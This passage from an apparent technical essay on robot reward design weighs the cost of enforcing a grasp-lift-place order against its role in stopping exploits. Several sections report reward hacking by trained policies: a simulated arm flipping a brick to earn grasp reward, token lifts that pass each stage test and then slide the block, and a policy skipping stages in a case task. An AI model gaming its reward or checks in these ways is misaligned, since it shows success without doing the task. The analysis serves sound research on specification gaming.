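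Another objection is that the wording of the task already determines whether the robot may skip a stage. If a person tells a robot to pick up the block and put it in the region, a robot that slides the block there has disobeyed, even if sliding does little harm. This objection is especially strong for VLAs, which act on written instructions. When an instruction names a stage, the designer should treat that stage as required unless there is a good reason not to.

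Many instructions are less specific. "Move the can next to the pot" allows both a push and a grasp. "Push the ball into the goal" names the method but doesn't rule out striking the table. A robot could obey even "pick up" by scooping the block off the table without closing its fingers on it. The card task also permits scooping, because its success condition tests only the card's height.

People also use "pick up" loosely. Someone who asks a robot to pick up a can and put it by the pot may only care where the can ends up. The designer can find out by asking whether pushing the can there would be acceptable.

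Even then, the wording can matter, because a VLA that repeatedly earns reward for pushing after an instruction to pick something up may learn to treat the two as interchangeable. That could cause trouble later, for example when it has to pick up a glass from a high shelf. A designer who means "pick up" literally should include a lift in the success condition.

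## What does the designer's order cost?

A designer who would accept the robot sliding an object may still write a reward that requires it to grasp and lift the object, usually because the robot learns more easily from that reward. This requirement is a drawback if it rules out a better way of doing the task.

### Fewer policies to choose from

Call a policy ordered if it goes through the stages in the designer's sequence. A robot trained without an order could also learn any of the ordered policies, so

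J(best ordered policy) ≤ J(best policy),

where J is the expected return under a reward for the task alone. Requiring the order can therefore never improve the best available policy, and it makes it worse whenever all the best routes break the order.

In the block example, the sparse reward measures only the task. The slide returns 6.05, while the grasp route returns 4.48 because it takes 30 more steps. Enforcing the designer's order therefore reduces the return by 1.57, or about a quarter. If the region were on a platform, the robot would have to lift the block anyway, so the order would not reduce the return. Nor would it if the designer wanted the lift for its own sake, because a reward for the task would then include the lift and a slide would no longer earn 6.05.

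In practice, a robot seldom learns the best policy of either kind. If it trains with an order, its distance from the best possible return has two parts:

J(best) − J(learned) = [J(best) − J(best ordered)] + [J(best ordered) − J(learned)].

The left-hand bracket is the return lost by enforcing the order, which more training can't recover. The right-hand bracket is the return the robot could still gain by learning. Removing the order eliminates the first loss, but the robot then has more routes to search and may end training further from the best return.

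### Optimal within a hierarchy

Researchers faced this trade-off in the 1990s in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a programmer divides a task into subtasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1998) gave a simulated robot a partly written program that fixes some decisions and leaves the robot to learn the others. For example, a program that allows only moves to the right or down excludes every policy that goes up or left. Their algorithm finds the best policy the program allows, which may not be the best overall.

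The program made learning much faster. In a simulated world of hallways and obstacles with about 3,600 states, the robot restricted by the program needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level of performance that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9 million. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and, with enough experience, finds the best policy overall, but after 20 million iterations it still hadn't done as well as the restricted robot.

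Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it gets the highest total reward among all policies that fit the programmer's hierarchy. A weaker standard, recursive optimality, requires only that the robot do each subtask in the best way for that subtask, given how it does the smaller subtasks within it. In one example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, losing one point per move. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the subtask is just to leave the room quickly, the robot uses the lower door whenever it is nearer, even when the upper door would make the whole trip shorter.

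Manipulation stages can have the same problem if a robot learns each one separately. A robot that learns only to grasp the block quickly might put a finger on the side that later has to sit against a wall. In the door example, the programmer can solve the problem by adding to each door the true cost of the journey remaining after it, but this requires knowing that cost. Training a single policy on the return of the whole episode also solves the problem, because the rewards for later stages then influence how the robot grasps, but the loss caused by the order itself remains.

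Reward machines have a stronger guarantee, but it applies only to the machine's own rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy for those rewards when the problem is small enough to store a value for every state in a table. Hierarchical methods may converge to a worse one. However, as Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, a machine may require event a before event b even where doing b first would be quicker.

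### Accepting every plan

Varricchione and colleagues address this by building a reward machine that accepts every plan a planning program can find. The program works from a planning domain, which lists the relevant facts about the world and the actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is taken, and effects, which hold afterwards.

The main example comes from CraftWorld, a grid world based on Minecraft, in which an agent has to build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. A sequential plan fixes the order of all the actions, while a partial-order plan fixes only the orders that matter, such as collecting the wood before using the factory.

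| What the machine accepts | Bridge example | Accepted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One sequential plan | Wood, then iron, then factory | 1 |
| One partial-order plan | Wood and iron in either order, then factory | 2 |
| All partial-order plans | The plan above, or wood and grass in either order, then toolshed | 4 |

The machine built from all the partial-order plans is the maximally permissive one. Its states record which steps the agent has completed and in what order. The agent loses a point per step until it reaches the goal, so faster routes earn more.

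The paper proves two theorems. One compares the best policies that an agent can learn with each kind of machine:

all partial-order plans ≥ one partial-order plan ≥ one sequential plan.

The ranking holds from every starting state if the machines come from the same planning domain, encode the same task and give their reward only at the end. The proof compares a partial-order plan with one of the sequential plans contained in it, so a sequential plan for a good route can still beat a partial-order plan for a slower route.

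The other theorem shows that the best policy under the permissive machine reaches the goal in the fewest possible actions if the planning domain is "adequate" for the goal. To be adequate, the domain must have facts that can express the goal, and a policy that reaches the goal in the fewest actions must pass through all the steps of some plan in the domain, in an order that the plan allows.

If every way of building a bridge requires wood, iron and a factory, a domain that lists only those three is adequate. If the agent could also build a rope bridge with grass, that domain is inadequate, because the planner can't produce the rope-bridge plan and the machine can't accept it. The omission lowers the best return only if the rope bridge is sometimes quicker.

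Varricchione and colleagues tested the machines on three CraftWorld tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. They made ten maps of 41 by 41 cells for each task. For each map, they trained one agent with the permissive machine and one with each single-plan machine. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with tests every 10,000 steps from five fixed starting positions.

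On all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine earned more reward than the single-plan agents as a group, and partial-order plans did better than sequential ones. But agents took longer to learn with the permissive machine, especially in the gold-or-gem task. One likely reason is that an agent has to learn what to do in each of the machine's states, and the permissive machine has more of them. By the paper's construction, the permissive machine for the bridge task has nine states, while a machine for one sequential plan needs only four.

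One map for the gold-or-gem task shows the possible downside of using a single plan. From the example's starting position, the quickest plan was to make an axe and collect the gem.

| Plans the machine accepted | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| All plans | 60 |
| Gem only | 60 |
| Gold by rope bridge only | 63 |
| Gold by iron bridge only | Never finished |

A designer who had chosen the gem plan would have lost nothing. Choosing the rope bridge would have added three steps, and choosing the iron bridge would have produced an agent that still couldn't do the task after 10 million training steps.

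The experiment favours the permissive machine in two ways. The researchers chose maps and starting positions so that different plans would be quickest from different places, which makes any single plan sometimes a poor choice. They also combined the results of all the single-plan agents, including those whose plans suited the map badly. The higher reward is therefore relative to a typical fixed plan rather than the best one.

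These experiments used grids, not robots. An agent in CraftWorld moves one cell at a time and picks up wood by stepping on it, so it never drops anything or misses a grasp. Varricchione and colleagues expect the approach to work with continuous movement, but leave testing this to future work. They also warn that the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

### The route nobody listed

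A designer could write a planning domain for the block as follows.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | None | Gripper at the block |
| Grasp | Gripper at the block | Block in the grip |
| Lift | Block in the grip | Block in the air |
| Move | Block in the air | Block above the region |
| Place | Block above the region | Block at rest in the region |

Each action needs the effect of the one before it, so this domain has only one plan. A maximally permissive machine built from it would be as strict as one with a single fixed sequence. The slide is quicker but includes no grasp or lift, so the domain is inadequate for the goal and the theorem doesn't guarantee the fastest policy.

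The designer can fix this by adding a "slide" action, with the gripper at the block as its precondition and the block at rest in the region as its effect. The machine then accepts both routes, and the robot can learn whichever is quicker. But the designer has to think of sliding first, and the new action wouldn't cover tipping or flipping the block into the region. Rewarding the outcome doesn't require the designer to list every method, and someone listing the ways to assemble a drawer might well have left out the flip that OmniReset's policy found.

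Even a complete list of actions can impose an unnecessary order if the designer learns the sequence from examples. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), which learns a reward from a few demonstrations, illustrates this limitation with table assembly. A robot can attach the four legs in any of 24 orders, but if every demonstration uses the same order, the learned reward discourages the other 23.

The same method can also discourage necessary backward steps. When a peg jams during insertion, the robot has to pull it partly out and try again at a different angle, and it is penalized for the lost progress. Because the penalty comes from potential-based shaping, the robot should regain most of the lost reward when the peg moves forward again. The penalty may still make the recovery harder to discover, because the robot loses reward before it learns that pulling back helps.

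### What the order buys

The main argument for enforcing an order is that it reduces exploration, which can determine whether the robot learns anything useful in time. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in two grid worlds. Their agents learned skills, such as fetching coffee, and a controller that chose which skill to use next. The controller could follow a sequential plan, follow a partial-order plan or choose freely. The researchers also trained agents by Q-learning, without skills or a plan.

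An earlier proof gives a ranking similar to the one for reward machines. The best policy overall is at least as good as the best one that can choose skills freely, which is at least as good as the best one under a partial-order plan. The best policy under a sequential plan ranks last. The ranking holds only if the plan solves the task and the planning model correctly predicts the effects of each skill.

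The ranking by learning speed was almost the opposite in OfficeWorld, where a robot fetches coffee and mail and delivers them to an office. The researchers arranged four tasks roughly from easy to hard, and the table shows results for the last one.

| Method | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | About 10 steps longer than the best route |
| Free choice of skills | At least 1.8 million | About the same; later about 5 steps longer than the best route |
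| Q-learning | 3.85 million | Best route |

The best method therefore depends on how many training steps are available. With 100,000, the partial-order plan is clearly better, and its roughly ten extra steps per journey hardly matter. With 5 million, Q-learning finds a shorter route. The 70,000 steps don't include all the practice behind the skills, which the agents had already used in three earlier tasks. But the agents with a free choice had the same advantage, so the plan seems to account for most of the difference between those two methods.

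MinecraftWorld, the other grid, was harder because an agent could undo its own work by accident. For instance, an agent carrying wood past a tool bench would turn the wood into a plank even if it needed the wood for something else. The sequential plan produced reasonable results after very little training, while the partial-order plan did no better than a free choice of skills. The strictest order was therefore the most useful in practice, even though the best policy under a looser plan is always at least as good.

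Illanes and colleagues also tried monitoring the plan during execution. The monitor searches for the shortest remaining part of the plan that would still reach the goal from the current state, so the agent can skip steps that a lucky accident has made unnecessary. In MinecraftWorld, this improved the partial-order plan considerably, though the resulting policies were still not very good. In the block task, such a monitor would detect that a stray push had already put the block in the region, and the robot wouldn't have to go back and lift it.

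How the designer imposes the order matters. The plans in this study restrict which skills the agent can choose, whereas a gate in a reward only withholds reward and leaves the robot free to slide the block. The researchers also tested potential-based reward shaping, which encouraged the agent to follow the plan without requiring it. The shaping made no noticeable difference in OfficeWorld and little in MinecraftWorld. The large gains in speed may therefore come from restricting the agent's choices, so a designer shouldn't assume that a gate will produce them.

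Some robot systems, such as Li and colleagues' contextual reward machine for grasping, restrict both the robot's actions and its rewards. In simulation, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a method that rewarded only the transitions between stages and 71% for one that rewarded only progress within them. Its attempts, including failures, were also shorter, averaging 273 steps compared with 391 and 462. But all three methods use stages, so the comparison doesn't measure what the order contributed.

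### Manipulation with and without an order

Several manipulation experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of order. They mostly measure how often the robot completes the task, not whether it finds the best route, so they are better evidence about the benefits of a fixed order than about its drawbacks.

The clearest example is *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a neural network to estimate a robot's progress from camera images and used the estimate as a reward. In one task, the robot must open a drawer, put an object in it and close it. Closing an empty drawer produces a final image much like that of a successful attempt, so the network needs a memory of what happened earlier to tell the two apart.

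The network was taught the order of the stages using demonstrations that had been cut into segments, with two neighbouring segments swapped, so that the drawer might close before the object went in. It was trained to give a progress score of zero from the first misplaced segment onward. The reward was then used to train policies on 18 simulated tasks that the network had not seen, starting from policies trained to imitate 20 demonstrations per task.

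| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.8% |
| Reward for success only | 6.8% |
| Learned reward without the swapped segments | 24.3% |
| Full method | 31.8% |

Removing the swapped segments lowered success by 7.5 percentage points, more than removing any other component. But most of the improvement over imitation remained without them, so frequent feedback about progress seems to matter more here than training on stage order. The reward given only for success was the most permissive, and it didn't improve on imitation.

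The benefit also depended on the task. The comparison was with ReWiND, an earlier learned reward that uses rewound videos to teach the network to recognise backward progress. The full method gained 14.2 points over ReWiND on nine tasks with strong physical prerequisites, such as opening a drawer before filling it, and 4.2 points on nine tasks with a more flexible order, such as setting a table. This is consistent with order helping mainly when the task requires it, although Chen and colleagues note that the groups also differ in the kinds of manipulation involved.

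The paper acknowledges that swapping segments can penalise valid orders. If every demonstration places the fork before the knife, a swapped version with the knife first scores zero even though the table ends up correctly set. The full method still beat ReWiND on every flexible task, so its other differences from ReWiND outweighed any harm from these false penalties. On a real robot, it succeeded in 23 of 40 trials across four tasks and ReWiND in 10 of 40, but this comparison also covers the whole method, not just the order.

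Order alone can be of little use if the robot gains nothing by continuing. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, compared several ways of rewarding a robot for matching a demonstration video. Their own reward, ORCA, estimates how well the robot has covered the frames of the video in order. The credit for the first j frames by time t is

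C(t, j) = max{C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j)},

where P(t, j) measures how closely the current image matches frame j. The credit for a frame is therefore multiplied by the credit for the frames before it. If the video showed a grasp and a lift, a robot that slid the block would match those frames poorly and get little credit for matching the last one.

On ten simulated manipulation tasks, with parts of each demonstration video sped up, ORCA averaged 0.50, where 1 equals the expert's return. A method that matched frames in any order averaged 0.04, and one that respected the order but let the robot collect reward while waiting at an intermediate frame averaged 0.01. ORCA also rewards the robot for covering the remaining frames, so its advantage can't come from order alone.

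ORCA's order isn't strict either. In one task, the robot had to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. ORCA usually trains the robot on another reward first, and without this step the robot pushed the bottle directly. Its arm started close enough to the stick to earn partial credit for the earlier frames.

GRPO, the training method behind pushcut, normally scores each attempt as a whole. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) instead compares attempts stage by stage, leaving out those that never entered the stage in question. On a set of long simulated tasks, it succeeded 99.1% of the time, against 88.4% for comparing whole attempts. Without the component that defines ordered prerequisites and tests for completing each stage, success was 96.8%, so the order accounts for at most 2.3 points of the 10.7-point gain.

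On a real robot, removing the stage rewards led the policy to take a shortcut that didn't complete the task. In *FlowDPG* (2026), the robot has to open a case, handle its pods, close the case and put it in place. With only the final bonus left, the policy often skipped the pods and went straight to placing the case. Its score for completed stages fell to 60% by the end of the sequence, below the score of the imitation policy it started from. The score was 76% when only the rewards for finishing stages were removed, and 80% when only those for progress within stages were removed.

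According to the paper, the policy skips stages because the closed case in the gripper looks nearly the same before it is opened and after it is closed again. A reward for each stage helps the policy tell these two moments apart. Unlike sliding the block into the region, this shortcut left the task unfinished, so enforcing the order had no downside here.

Two other methods give weaker evidence for the same benefit. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents struggled to follow the right sequence without an explicit stage structure. *ARM-FM* (2025) added rewards from a reward machine to a sparse reward on five simulated manipulation tasks and, after careful tuning, reached a high success rate. A robot that skipped the machine's steps could still earn the sparse reward by reaching the goal.

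Designers can also make exploration easier in other ways. OmniReset, for example, used varied starting states to learn assembly tasks without an imposed order. An order would have been less useful for learning there, but it could still have ruled out the drawer policy's route.

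## Does enforcing the order stop exploits?

A strict order does not prevent every exploit, though a designer might accept slower routes and a narrower choice of policies if it did. In the block example, strict gating cuts the return of the slide from 6.87 to 0.82. But a gate opens whenever its stage indicator holds, and a robot can sometimes make the indicator hold without doing what the designer intended.

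### The flipped Lego brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), a simulated arm flipped a Duplo brick instead of stacking it. The task was to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm made no progress with a reward for stacking alone, so the researchers added rewards for two earlier stages.

| Stage | Stage indicator | Reward |
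|---|---|---|
| Reach | Grip point between the fingers is in a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Bricks stacked | 1 |

The grasp indicator measures the brick's height rather than the grip itself because, according to the paper, that height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". During the design of the reward, however, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasp reward by flipping the brick over.

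The arm received a fixed reward once the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up, as Krakovna confirmed when discussing the essay later. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top, which was evidently high enough. The essay, by Krakovna and colleagues, describes this as a reward for the height of the bottom face, which suggests incorrectly that more height earned more reward.

This difference changes the explanation of what went wrong. If the reward had grown with height, the arm would have earned more by lifting the brick well above the table than by flipping it. Because the reward was fixed, a flip earned the same 0.25 as a lift and was easier. A person watching would have seen the arm skip the grasp, but the program recorded one, so a gate that depended on this indicator would have opened.

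The most detailed version of the reward had such a gate. While the brick counted as grasped, the arm earned between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on how close the brick was to its target position on the other brick. With the faulty height measurement, the arm could have flipped the brick and then pushed it toward the other brick for extra reward.

Popov and colleagues also describe two failures in which the arm did grasp the brick. In one, it held the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it avoided stacking, even though stacking would have earned more in the long run, because the grasp reward would have stopped before the stack reward began. Enforcing the order would not have prevented either failure, since the arm had reached the stages in order but went no further.

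### A token lift

The robot can exploit the reward even when the measurements are correct. In the block task, it can pinch the block, raise it just past the 4 cm that counts as a lift, drop it and slide it the rest of the way. This is token compliance, in which the robot passes every test in the right order but abandons each behaviour as soon as its test is over.

In the earlier example, the slide took 30 steps from the first touch. Suppose the robot drops the block after step 40, touches it again at step 45 and slides it into the region by step 75.

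| Route | Grasp | Lift | At rest in the region | Return under strict gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | Step 30 | Step 40 | Step 80 | 6.70 |
| Plain slide | Never | Never | Step 50 | 0.82 |
| Token lift, then slide | Step 30 | Step 40 | Step 75 | 6.93 |

The token lift beats the carry because it finishes five steps sooner, as long as it succeeds at least 95% as often. A simple reward machine would not detect it, because the machine stays in its "lifted" state after the block falls and moves to "placed" when the block comes to rest in the region.

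This is worse for the owner of the full cup than having no gate, because the token lift drops the cup from 4 cm before dragging it, while the plain slide only drags it.

### What stricter tests rule out

The designer can add tests to close this route, but each one also rejects some behaviour that may be perfectly good.

| Added test | What it stops | What it also rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The fingers grip the block while it is more than 4 cm up | Tossing or flipping the block past the height test | Carrying the block securely on top of the fingers |
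| Grip and height last for 10 steps | The briefest lifts | Lifting the block over a low ridge and putting it straight down |
| Grip and height last from the lift until the block is over the region | Dropping the block and dragging it | Putting the block down on the way to get a better grip |

The 10-step test does not remove the advantage of a token lift, because the robot can move the block closer to the goal during those 10 steps. If it carries the block a quarter of the way before dropping it, the remaining slide takes about 23 steps and the robot finishes at step 78, sooner than if it had carried the block all the way. If it instead held the block still for the 10 steps, it would finish at step 85, later than the full carry.

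Requiring grip and height throughout the move stops the robot from dragging the block, but the reward also has to handle accidental drops. If one drop rules out the placing reward for the rest of the episode, the robot has no incentive to pick the block up again. If the program lets it start again from the grasp, the robot can recover from a drop halfway. But when the block falls inside the target region, the robot has to take it out and carry it back in to earn the reward, even though the block is already where the designer wanted it.

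Real success conditions involve similar choices. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on opening a drawer and on taking an eraser out of a box. The drawer had to be more than about 70% open with the gripper still on the handle, so a robot that opened it fully and let go would fail. The eraser had to lie on the table outside the box, with the gripper open and withdrawn, so a robot that flicked the eraser over the rim would pass.

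### Progress learned from demonstrations

Many researchers now train a neural network to estimate task progress from camera images, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of writing stage tests by hand. They then reward the robot according to the estimate. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. The most common way to produce training labels automatically is to treat later images in a successful demonstration as closer to completion.

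*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels, giving the image at step t of a T-step demonstration the label t/T. If people demonstrate the 80-step carry, an image of the grasp at step 30 gets 0.375 and one of the lifted block at step 40 gets 0.5. Every image of the block partway to the region shows it in the air and has a label above 0.5. The network has only seen the lift come before the move, though nobody has written a rule requiring that order.

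The labels don't cover slides, so a slide's score depends on which demonstrated images it resembles. A block on the table with the gripper beside it looks like the reach, so the network may give it 0.25 or less however far the block has moved, and the robot then earns little for a valid route. Or the network may respond mainly to how close the block is to the region and give a high score, even if the block is stuck against an obstacle and will never get there. A designer can work out what a slide earns by reading the code for a hand-written gate, but has to test a learned model to find out.

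In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared reward models on 36 real attempts at folding a T-shirt, 12 each of success, partial success and failure, and found both kinds of error. GVL recognised none of the successes, while VLC recognised all of the successes but none of the failures. The attempts were not chosen for unusual routes, so the comparison shows only that learned models can err badly in either direction.

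ReWiND tries to prevent overestimates of progress by training on rewound videos. The researchers cut a demonstration at a random point and add some of the preceding frames in reverse, with falling progress labels, so that a robot that has just gripped a cup appears to let go of it. In *SARM*, which also uses rewinding, the full model classified 35 of the 36 folding attempts correctly, compared with 30 when rewinding was removed. But a rewound video shows only the demonstrated route in reverse, so it gives no information about other ways to complete the task.

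### Models with stages

Time is a poor measure of progress when demonstrations vary in speed. In T-shirt folding, Chen and colleagues found that the same fully flattened shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Their model therefore uses stages that people mark in the videos. An image in stage k gets the label

y = P + α × τ,

where P is the share of the task taken up by all earlier stages, α is the average share taken up by stage k, and τ runs from 0 to 1 within the stage. One network predicts the stage and another the progress within it.

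This builds in the designer's order more firmly than time labels do. The researchers discarded any demonstration that lacked part of the planned sequence. The same rule would exclude every demonstration of sliding the block, because a slide has no grasp or lift.

The progress credited to a robot that slides the object would depend on which stage the model predicts. In the carry, reaching takes up the first 25% of the task, and grasping and lifting take up the next 25%. If the model classified the slide as reaching, the robot's progress could not exceed 0.25. If it classified the slide as moving, progress would start at 0.5, and the robot would get credit for a grasp and a lift it never made.

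Chen and colleagues mostly used the model to choose which parts of demonstrations a policy should imitate, giving more weight to parts that raised the progress score and none to parts that lowered it. Training could therefore exclude an unfamiliar but valid method if the model wrongly scored it as lost progress.

A later version, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), might at least recognise the slide. It replaces task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, plus a class for anything else. A model that can recognise pushing could identify a slide even if every demonstration of the task showed a grasp, but it would still have to learn that pushing brings this task closer to completion. The researchers also had people label about 100 of the robot's own attempts to adapt the model, so the labellers could approve a new route if one appeared early enough.

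### Rewarding familiar movements

In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) extract stages from the robot's movements instead of asking people to mark them. They collect successful attempts from demonstrations and earlier training runs, and split each one wherever the gripper opens or closes substantially. Within each part, they find moments when the hand almost stops and label the actions leading up to them as progress. They train a vision-language model to predict the labelled actions and use its predictions as an extra reward.

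When a robot carries a block, the divisions fall where its fingers close on the block and where they release it. A robot that slides the block can keep its fingers closed throughout, so its attempt has no divisions and perhaps only one pause, at the end. Even if the training data included successful slides, they would produce fewer labels than carries. The method tends to favour grasping, although nobody has required it.

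The learned reward doesn't forbid sliding, because Lu and colleagues add it to the sparse reward for success. The combined reward resembles a set of ungated stage bonuses, where a fast or reliable slide can still earn more total reward. On a set of simulated tasks, adding the learned reward raised the success rate from 85.8% to 90.2%. The researchers don't report whether it changed the robot's choice of route.

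*Dream2Reward* (2026) describes a model that learns only from successful demonstrations and scores each change in the scene by how well it matches the change the model predicts for a successful attempt. If the gripper reaches the block and then lifts it in every demonstration, a sideways push after the reach would probably score badly.

### Withholding reward when the match is poor

Yang and colleagues designed RARM to avoid rewarding states that only look close to completion. It needs one successful demonstration, which it divides into short clips. Each clip has a progress value based on its position in the demonstration. During training, RARM finds the clip that best matches the robot's latest movements. If the match is strong enough and the clip's progress value is higher than any reached so far, the robot gets a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0 and the progress estimate doesn't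 change.

RARM sets a separate match threshold for each clip. It compares the demonstration with itself to find the highest score each clip can get, then accepts matches within 0.5 of that score. This gate depends on the model's confidence, unlike the gates discussed earlier, which require the robot to have completed a stage.

Suppose the demonstration of the carry has 16 clips, the first four of which show the reach. A robot that matches every clip in turn earns 16. A robot that slides the block along the table instead might match the four reaching clips, then nothing until the block is in place, when it matches the last clip. It earns only 5, because jumping from the fourth clip to the last brings the same reward of 1 as moving forward one clip. RARM therefore favours the demonstrated route without strictly enforcing its order.

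In simulation, Yang and colleagues also give a reward of 5 for success and subtract 0.5 per step. If success ends the episode, the slide avoids 15 in penalties, before discounting, by finishing 30 steps sooner. The weight on the progress reward then determines whether the carry or the slide earns more.

The confidence gate seems to make the model harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. For every model, they gave a reward of 1 whenever its progress estimate reached a new high.

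| Reward model | Reward for the failed fold, as a share of the successful one |
|---|---|
| RARM | 50% |
| VIP | 82% |
| RoboDopamine | 84% |
| RoboMeter | 88% |
| GVL | 97% |
| RARM without the confidence gate | About 189% |

A single pair of attempts is weak evidence, but the results on a real robot support the same conclusion. After 90 training attempts at folding clothes, the robot succeeded in 25 of 30 tests with RARM, 9 with RoboMeter and 7 with a reward for success alone. In a task where one arm hands a container to the other, the robot succeeded 5 times with RoboMeter and 14 times with the success-only reward, so a misleading estimate of progress can be worse than none.

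Even RARM gave the failed fold half as much reward as the successful one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that camera images may not show how stable a grasp is or how much force the robot applies. A loose pinch could therefore earn the reward for a firm grip, much as the flipped brick earned the reward for a lifted one.

### No test on an unfamiliar route

None of these papers tests its reward model on a successful method known to be missing from the demonstrations. No such test seems to have been published elsewhere, though one may exist. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues include unusual subtask orders in what they call the most demanding test of robustness. They also point out that tests using only successful, steadily advancing demonstrations can't show whether a model measures progress or just elapsed time.

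*ReWiND* comes close in one experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 17 simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen, and collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The model usually ranked the attempts correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Some policies may have succeeded in unfamiliar ways, since they had no demonstrations to copy, but the researchers don't separate the attempts by method. They list different ways of solving a task among the variations their model should handle, but their test of this only changes the wording of the instructions.

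In *SARM*, a second task was taking dishes out of a rack, with an optional handover between the robot's two arms. The model correctly classified 30 of 36 attempts, including 10 of the 12 successes. The handover is a stage the robot can legitimately skip, but that option was part of the task from the start, and the results don't show whether the model classified attempts with and without a handover equally well.

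Yang and colleagues tested how well a robot trained with RARM recovers when something moves its arm during a task. Its success rate on a set of long simulated tasks fell from 95.6% to 78.9% after a 10 cm displacement and to 48.2% after 20 cm. The robot therefore tolerates some departure from the demonstration, but it could still return to the same method afterward. Yang and colleagues describe covering distinct strategies as an open direction.

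The can task from *SimpleVLA-RL* would make a good test, because its demonstrations all show grasping but the trained policy learned to push the can instead. Researchers could train a reward model on the demonstrations and use it to score successful pushes, pushes that stop short of the target, and token lifts followed by a push. If the model scored successful pushes no higher than failed ones, it would be penalising the unfamiliar method. If it gave nearly full marks to pushes that stopped just short of the target, a robot could earn most of the reward without finishing the task.

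## How can a reward allow some shortcuts and rule out others?

Strict gating withholds the placing reward from every slide, while a sparse reward gives it to every slide that ends in the region. Many designers want something in between. They might accept a slow push but not a strike, or allow a slide only if it doesn't scratch the table.

### Building the requirement into the task

The designer can rule out a shortcut by choosing a goal that it can't reach. For example, in the Fetch pick-and-place task, a simulated arm moves a 5 cm box to a target position. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, put every target between 10 and 45 cm above the table to force the robot to grasp the box instead of pushing it. In their tests, the box had to finish within 7 cm of the target, so a box on the table always failed. The reward had no term for grasping, so the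 robot had to lift the box but not necessarily grasp it.

Raised targets make the task hard to learn, because random movements almost never lift a box. Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released the task in that form in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, with a tolerance of 5 cm.

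In this version, half of the targets are on the table and the other half are 0 to 45 cm above it, according to *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A box on the table can also satisfy targets less than 5 cm up, which are about a ninth of the raised half. A robot that never lifts the box can therefore reach

50% + 50% × 5/45 ≈ 56%

of the targets. The current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, mentions only a random height between 0 and 45 cm. If that applied to every target, pushing would reach just 11% of them, so researchers should check the code of the version they use.

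The table targets probably help because the training method treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever position the box reached. Early attempts leave the box on the table, so the robot first learns to reach positions there. Tomar, Sathuluri and Ravindran (2019) suggest in *MaMiC* that practicing with these positions doesn't match the real task well if every target is in the air. Allowing the shortcut for some targets may therefore help a robot learn to lift the box to targets in the air.

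Mixing low and high targets doesn't make the robot lift a box whose target is on the table, because the policy knows where the target is and can push the box to low targets and lift it to high ones. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) uses a modified Fetch task that instructs the robot to "pick up" a block and move it to a target on or above the table. The success condition checks only that the block is within 5 cm of the target, so sliding the block to a target on the table would count as success.

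Obstacles can also fail to rule out shortcuts. *Follow the Object* (2020) put obstacles between the box and the target even in tasks where the robot could not grasp with its gripper. An obstacle rules out sliding only if the robot can't push the object around it. If the robot can see the obstacle, it may also go back to sliding when the path is clear.

A required orientation can exclude sliding too. The hardest level of the Real Robot Challenge specifies both a position in the air and an orientation, according to Max Planck Society's *Source code for trifinger_simulation.tasks.move_cube*. For a block on a table, the designer could require it to finish on a different face, which sliding alone can't achieve. But the robot might tip the block over instead of lifting it. Plappert and colleagues report that robots usually learn a mixture of pushing and rolling in the Fetch pushing task, where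 the fingers are locked.

### Charging for the harm

If the designer objects to scratches, the reward can subtract a small amount for every centimetre the block moves while touching the table. Suppose the slide in the block example covers 30 cm, at 1 cm per step from step 21 to step 50. With a charge of λ per centimetre, the slide returns

6.05 − 21.1 × λ,

where 21.1 is the sum of the discounts for those 30 steps. Carrying returns 4.48 under the same reward, so it is better when λ is above about 0.075. At 0.05 the slide returns 5.00 and remains the better route, and at 0.1 it returns 3.94. Unlike a gate, the charge leaves room for minor contact. Nudging the block the last 2 cm costs at most 0.2 at the higher price.

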